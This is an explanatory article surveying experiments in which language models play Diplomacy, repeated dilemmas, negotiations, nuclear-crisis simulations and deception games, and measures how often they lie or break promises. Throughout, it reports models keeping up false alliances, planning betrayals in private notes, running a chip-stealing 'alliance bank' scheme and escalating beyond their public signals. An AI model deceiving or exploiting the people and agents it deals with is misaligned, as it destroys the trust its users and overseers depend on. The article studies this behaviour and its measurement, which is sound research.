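Tests with language models cost much less than tests with people, because the models can play one another for a few dollars a game. Researchers can also have the models write down a private plan before they speak, which helps distinguish a lie from a change of mind. Since 2025, several teams have used general-purpose chatbots in this way to study promises in Diplomacy and in simpler games.

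### o3 schemes and Claude keeps the peace

In June 2025, the technology publication Every began streaming *AI Diplomacy*, a series of Diplomacy games played by 18 language models. Each power could send up to five messages before every move, to one player or to all of them. Alex Duffy, who built the project, wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure. According to the line below his article's headline, the most successful models had learned to lie and betray.

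According to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before turning on its partners. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win, o3 led a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting it from elimination, and then won the game itself. Protecting Germany was good strategy as well as deceit, because it avoided England's mistake in the earlier example, where England crippled Germany and left nobody to hold back Turkey.

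Anthropic's Claude models preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat. Their losses had more to do with reluctance to attack than with honesty, since a player who is reluctant to attack will lose whether their messages are true or false.

Every describes these games as stories and doesn't count wins, lies or betrayals. Its later article, *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, describes 20-game tests against weaker opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best player under basic instructions, although o3 led overall. New instructions to play aggressively turned GPT-5 from a "patsy" into a strong contender. How readily a model attacked therefore depended heavily on a few lines of instructions, so it is risky to judge its character from its results.

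### How often models kept their promises

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) then turned the project into a research tool in *Democratizing Diplomacy*. They always gave France to the model under test and the other six powers to a small model, Devstral Small. Each tested model played 20 games, with three rounds of talks before each move and a limit of 1925 in game years.

The researchers also checked whether four models kept their promises, over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the clearest promise France made, and a second copy compared it with France's next orders. A promise counted as broken if France acted against it or failed to act on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent; the other two models fell in between.

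| Model | Broke promises to stay neutral | Broke promises of defence or non-aggression | Broke promises to join an attack | Broke promises to support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood how much each promise would limit them, and broke the most restrictive ones. Playing badly could produce similar results. A model that ordered every unit to hold would keep all its promises of neutrality and break all its promises to attack. Under basic instructions, Mistral Small ordered 59 per cent of its units to hold, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the tested models' orders. Support orders are particularly easy to get wrong. The judges were also fallible, agreeing on 84 per cent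 of a sample of 50 messages.

Kimi K2 was one of the two strongest players in the whole benchmark, but its broken promises may not explain its success. Nearly half of its promises were to join attacks, and every model usually broke promises of that kind. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises and broken each kind at its own usual rate, the share it broke would have risen from about 35 to 40 per cent. The kinds of promises the two models made therefore account for about a third of the gap between their rates of promise-breaking.

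o3, the other leading model, kept good relations with its neighbours even when it had a large army, while Kimi didn't. The researchers suspected that friendship was holding o3 back, because it was reluctant to take centres from allies. They ran the test again without any messages. o3's lead over Kimi grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points, on a scale where a centre or an extra year of survival is worth one point.

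If the researchers are right, an ally's trust can hurt a player more than it helps. However, the 0.65-point lead was so uncertain that the increase could easily be due to chance. Judging by the reported p-values, the two leads differ by less than one standard error. Six small models may also have been poor allies, so that o3 gave up attacks and got little in return.

Another experiment tested lies directly. The researchers set up a position in 1920 where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one specified method. Lies won over some of the other players, all run by Mistral Small, in 11 per cent of attempts. Lies and sincere apologies both worked clearly better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The test stopped after one round of talks, before anyone could discover a lie, so it measured only the immediate gains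 from lying, not any later harm to the liar.

In September 2026, posts on a news aggregator described a chart in which lying was correlated with skill in most model families, although GPT-6 Astra led without needing to lie. If the description is accurate, the strongest model is an exception to the pattern that Every saw in 2025. We still wouldn't know whether it would have won more often by lying once.

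### Planned lies in repeated games

Simpler games make it easier to see who gains from a lie. In *When Agents Lie* (ICML 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put five agents at a time into six games of ten rounds each. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced in turn what it would do, and chose its real action after hearing the others. It then saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. It could read these ratings when planning the next round.

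The private plan shows whether an agent meant its announcement. An agent that planned one thing, announced another and then followed its plan had lied. One that announced its plan and later did something else had broken a promise without lying, which is what Meta said CICERO did. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had planned over 90 per cent of the breaks. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements in that game, so it seems to have mostly reacted to what the others said.

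Every model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude broke none of its announcements in one game and 62 per cent in another. GPT-5.2 broke between 15 and 97 per cent of its announcements, and Llama between 10 and 99 per cent.

The most revealing game is the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report imply that an expensive meal is worth 5 points more than a cheap one to the person who eats it, but adds 1.2 points to everyone's share of the bill. Each diner earns 3 points if all five order cheap meals and 2 if all five order expensive ones. But whatever the others order, a diner gains 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 points by switching to the expensive meal.

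| Group | What the agents did | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Five GPT-5.2 | Announced cheap, ordered expensive | 2.00 each |
| Five Llama | Announced expensive, ordered cheap | 2.99 each |
| One Claude, four GPT-5.2 | Ordered expensive throughout, and soon announced it truthfully | 2.00 each |
| One Llama, four GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 ordered expensive while Llama sometimes ordered cheap | Llama 0.82, GPT-5.2 2.37 |
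| One Llama, four Claude | Claude ordered expensive while Llama ordered cheap more often | Llama 0.02, Claude 2.62 |

The first two groups both broke nearly all their announcements, so counting lies would not distinguish them. But one did as badly as constant selfishness allows, and the other did almost as well as full cooperation. Llama's false announcements made it look greedier than it was.

In the third group, Claude and GPT-5.2 began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about nine times in ten. The lie stopped being useful once nobody believed it, and by the fourth round both models told the truth. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4. They had become honest without becoming cooperative, and their payoffs never changed because they never stopped ordering expensive meals.

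Llama did poorly in mixed groups because it tended to treat announcements as true and respond in kind. The payoffs are consistent with the majority always ordering expensive meals and Llama ordering cheap ones in roughly 31 per cent of rounds alongside GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent alongside Claude. The payoff gaps between Llama and the majority appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. They widened when Llama spoke last, after receiving everyone else's messages. Across all the mixed groups, Shi and colleagues found gaps as large as 5 points, the full difference between the two meals.

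Lying clearly helped the liar here and kept helping, but Llama had few ways to respond. It couldn't exclude a liar or choose another partner. It could protect itself by ordering an expensive meal, but that took 1.2 points from each of the other players, not just the liar. In Diplomacy, a player who stops believing Austria can withdraw support from Austria alone. The gaps were also much smaller in the other five games, at no more than about 0.45 points, because a trusting player's cooperation benefited the others less directly.

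In other games, repetition made some agents more truthful. When players paid into a shared fund, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke almost all their announcements in the first round but no more than a tenth by the last few rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, however, GPT-5.2 broke 10 per cent of its announcements in the first round and more than a third by the fifth, apparently because it had learned that others would volunteer.

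The method may partly explain the high share of planned lies. The instructions told agents to maximise their own outcome, asked them separately what they would do and what they would say, and reminded them that the final choice was private. *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis (Shi, 2026), also reports one-round games in which the researchers assigned each agent its announcement. Nine models departed from the assigned announcements in 57 per cent of cases, usually without writing anything to suggest that they saw this as breaking a promise. An agent has less reason to keep a promise it did not choose. These models often seem to have worked out the best move and ignored the announcement, which is a different failing from setting out to deceive.

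### Bargaining with no second meeting

Business negotiations offer more room for persuasion. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain in pairs over a job offer, a licence and the price of a service, using cases adapted from university business courses. Each pair had up to six rounds of messages. The researchers measured each side's share of the "pie", the total gain from a deal compared with walking away. If a seller would accept as little as $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200, the pie is $100, and a price of $160 gives the seller 60 per cent of it.

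Other language models then read the transcripts without being told whose they were, judged how much each negotiator had lied, and gave it a reputation score. Negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to win a larger share. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in lying was associated with a share 1.9 percentage points higher. The same increase in the difference in reputation scores was associated with a share 1.8 points lower.

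This result doesn't show that a trusted negotiator would get worse deals next time, although it may seem to count against the view that trust pays. The reputation score came from a judge who read the conversation, and there was no later negotiation in which an opponent could have used it. In other research on repeated games, reputation means what other players expect of someone before they decide how to treat them. A negotiator who concedes a lot may seem fair to a judge and end up with a small share for the same reason.

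The gain from lying is also surprisingly small. These negotiators had nothing to lose after the deal, so lying should have helped them about as much as it ever does. In the seller and buyer example, the typical advantage would be worth $1.90.

The models that lied most did not always do best. Grok 4 competed well with a lie rate of about 11 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 per cent for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 50 per cent when price was the only issue and 23 per cent when there were several, but it was among the weakest models on price. GPT-5.2 had one of the two best reputation scores despite its lies. Either the judges didn't hold all its lies against it or its other conduct made up for them.

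Zhu and colleagues think that bargaining over price alone encourages lying because negotiators rely on claims about their costs, deadlines or rival offers, which the other side can't check. Sharp similarly advised Diplomacy players to lie about their reasons but not about their moves.

### Signals in a nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested models in a longer contest, where early behavior could shape later expectations. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, played by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action from the same ladder of options, from surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides remembered recent turns best, but any large gap between an opponent's signal and its action stayed in memory for the rest of the game.

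Nine games had no stated deadline, and in the other twelve the players were told when the crisis would end. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Signals that matched actions | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

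Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals about equally often overall, but Claude's mismatches came at more important moments. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At the middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled, and at the highest levels 60 per cent were. This resembles Sobel's pattern of telling the truth at first and lying when the stakes are high. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the results, Claude notes in its private reasoning before one such escalation that its rival probably expects more restraint.

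Some of that pattern could come from how Payne sorted the turns. An action that goes further than its signal is more likely to land in the high group, even if the player makes such jumps at random. But the sorting doesn't explain why so many low-level signals were accurate. Opponents also kept trusting Claude. They rated it highly credible on 51 per cent of occasions, almost the same as GPT-5.2, while they rated Gemini highly credible on only 21 per cent.

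GPT-5.2 was mostly truthful and restrained in the games without a deadline, and it lost all four against other models. Payne argues that its opponents learned they could safely escalate. Honesty again coincided with passivity. The opponents exploited their knowledge that GPT-5.2 would do little, and they could have exploited the model just as easily if it had made threats and failed to carry them out. A truthful player could have announced a strong response and then followed through.

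With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, and on turn 18 it threatened to escalate but did almost nothing. On turn 19, just before the deadline, it launched a large nuclear campaign. Gemini had identified the empty threats and predicted a conventional attack.

GPT-5.2's timing was what the older view would recommend, but its method was different, because its final signal matched the level of attack it chose. The simulation's random accidents then raised the attack to full nuclear war. Gemini was wrong because it had seen earlier threats come to nothing, and an honest signal can surprise other players when it comes from one who often bluffs.

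The samples are small. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two had been equally strong in every game, one of them would have won all three games of one kind and lost all three of the other about 3 per cent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, which may account for some of the change. And with only two players, no third power could reward an honest side with an alliance or help punish a treacherous one.

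### When the rules require betrayal or lies

John Nash and three other game theorists designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Each of the four players starts with chips of one colour, and they take turns placing chips on piles. A player whose chip matches the colour of the one below captures the pile. Anyone who runs out of chips is out of the game unless they can persuade another player to give them some, and the last player left wins. Nobody can win without help, but only one player can win, so every alliance has to end. Unlike in Diplomacy, loyal partners cannot aim for a shared draw.

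In January 2026, a developer used the game to test four models over 162 games. The results depended strikingly on length.

| Game | Typical length | GPT-OSS 120B won | Gemini 3 Flash won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chips each | 17 turns | 67% | 9% |
| 7 chips each | 54 turns | 10% | 90% |

Gemini most often tricked other players by offering to keep their chips in an "alliance bank", promising to return them, and later closing the bank. It often avoided saying anything plainly false. Across the models, a log of players' private notes contained 107 cases in which the notes contradicted what the player told others. In one, a player planned to use an ally and then betray them while telling its intended victim that they could both win. GPT-OSS never wrote private notes, so the log contains no evidence of whether it meant its promises.

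Players usually have more reason to keep their word in longer games, but here Gemini, the more elaborate deceiver, did better in them. One reason may be that a scheme like the bank needs time to gather chips before it helps the deceiver. The victims also kept handing chips over, so a long game gave Gemini more chances to exploit them. But longer games are also harder to follow, and Gemini may have kept better track of the chips. Changing the number of chips changed both the length of the game and its difficulty, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

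In 16 games between four copies of Gemini, none of the copies mentioned a bank. They proposed taking turns instead. So under the same rules, Gemini cheated weaker opponents but dealt more fairly with copies of itself.

Blood on the Clocktower goes further by requiring some players to deceive from the start. Most players are on a good team, and a few are on an evil team led by the Demon. Only the evil players know who is on which side. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon, so a Demon who admitted its role would lose almost at once.

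In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games in which one model controlled the whole good team and another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which means it would win about 92 per cent of games between them. The rating combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars, so it doesn't measure lying alone.

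In one game the Demon, played by GPT-6 Astra, claimed to be an Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. One of its teammates suggested that the Demon accuse him, since his power would work even after his death. The Demon did so, the good players executed him, and one of them later confirmed that he had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table and survived to win. It gained that trust by making a true accusation that hurt its own team, as a treacherous ally in Diplomacy may gain trust by giving honest support for years.

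This doesn't show that lying is the best policy in general, because the evil team has no honest way to win. So Long Sucker allows honest play for a while, but most alliances in it cannot end honestly. In Diplomacy, a player can refuse to make promises, announce attacks, end an alliance by agreement or settle for a draw. Results from the other two games apply less to Diplomacy when a player still has these options, but a player who needs one last centre from a trusting ally may have very few.

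### Skill, instructions and memory

o3 lied a great deal in Every's games and often did well, but it was also an excellent tactician. In the later tests, its lead over Kimi K2 was largest when neither could send messages. A strong model may win because it moves well and lie because it is capable of it, in which case the two would go together even if lying gained nothing.

The figures below are invented. Each model wins equally often with and without lies, but the stronger one lies more.

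| Model | Games with lies | Won | Games without lies | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 40 | 12 (30%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Weaker | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Both together | 50 | 13 (26%) | 150 | 27 (18%) |

The last row alone misleadingly suggests that lying raised the chance of winning from 18 to 26 per cent. Comparing a model with itself, and changing only whether it is free to lie, avoids this error.

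A test of honesty also has to control for the players' other instructions. Telling Devstral Small to attack more raised its wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten. If one player is told to be ruthless and another to be honest, the ruthless one may win because it also uses its armies better. A fair test would give both players the same advice about attacking and forbid only one to lie.

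The lack of memory between games is harder to fix. Agents in several of these studies remembered betrayals within a game, but their records were cleared before the next one, so no reputation lasted long. When Bhandary and colleagues showed agents their neighbours' records, the agents broke promises of peace less often. An honest Diplomacy player such as Ohlman expects most of the reward for honesty to come in later games, when people who remember him choose him as a partner. None of the Diplomacy experiments with language models allowed for that reward.

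A better test would be affordable. Suppose a version of o3 that never lied won one game in seven, and a version free to lie at one well-chosen moment won one in five. Researchers would need about 680 games with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Duffy and colleagues spent $250 on 20 games with o3. At that rate, the 1,360 games would cost about $17,000, less than the roughly $20,000 that Patel spent on Clocktower. Using stronger opponents that remembered earlier games would cost more, but those are the opponents against whom a reputation for honesty could matter.
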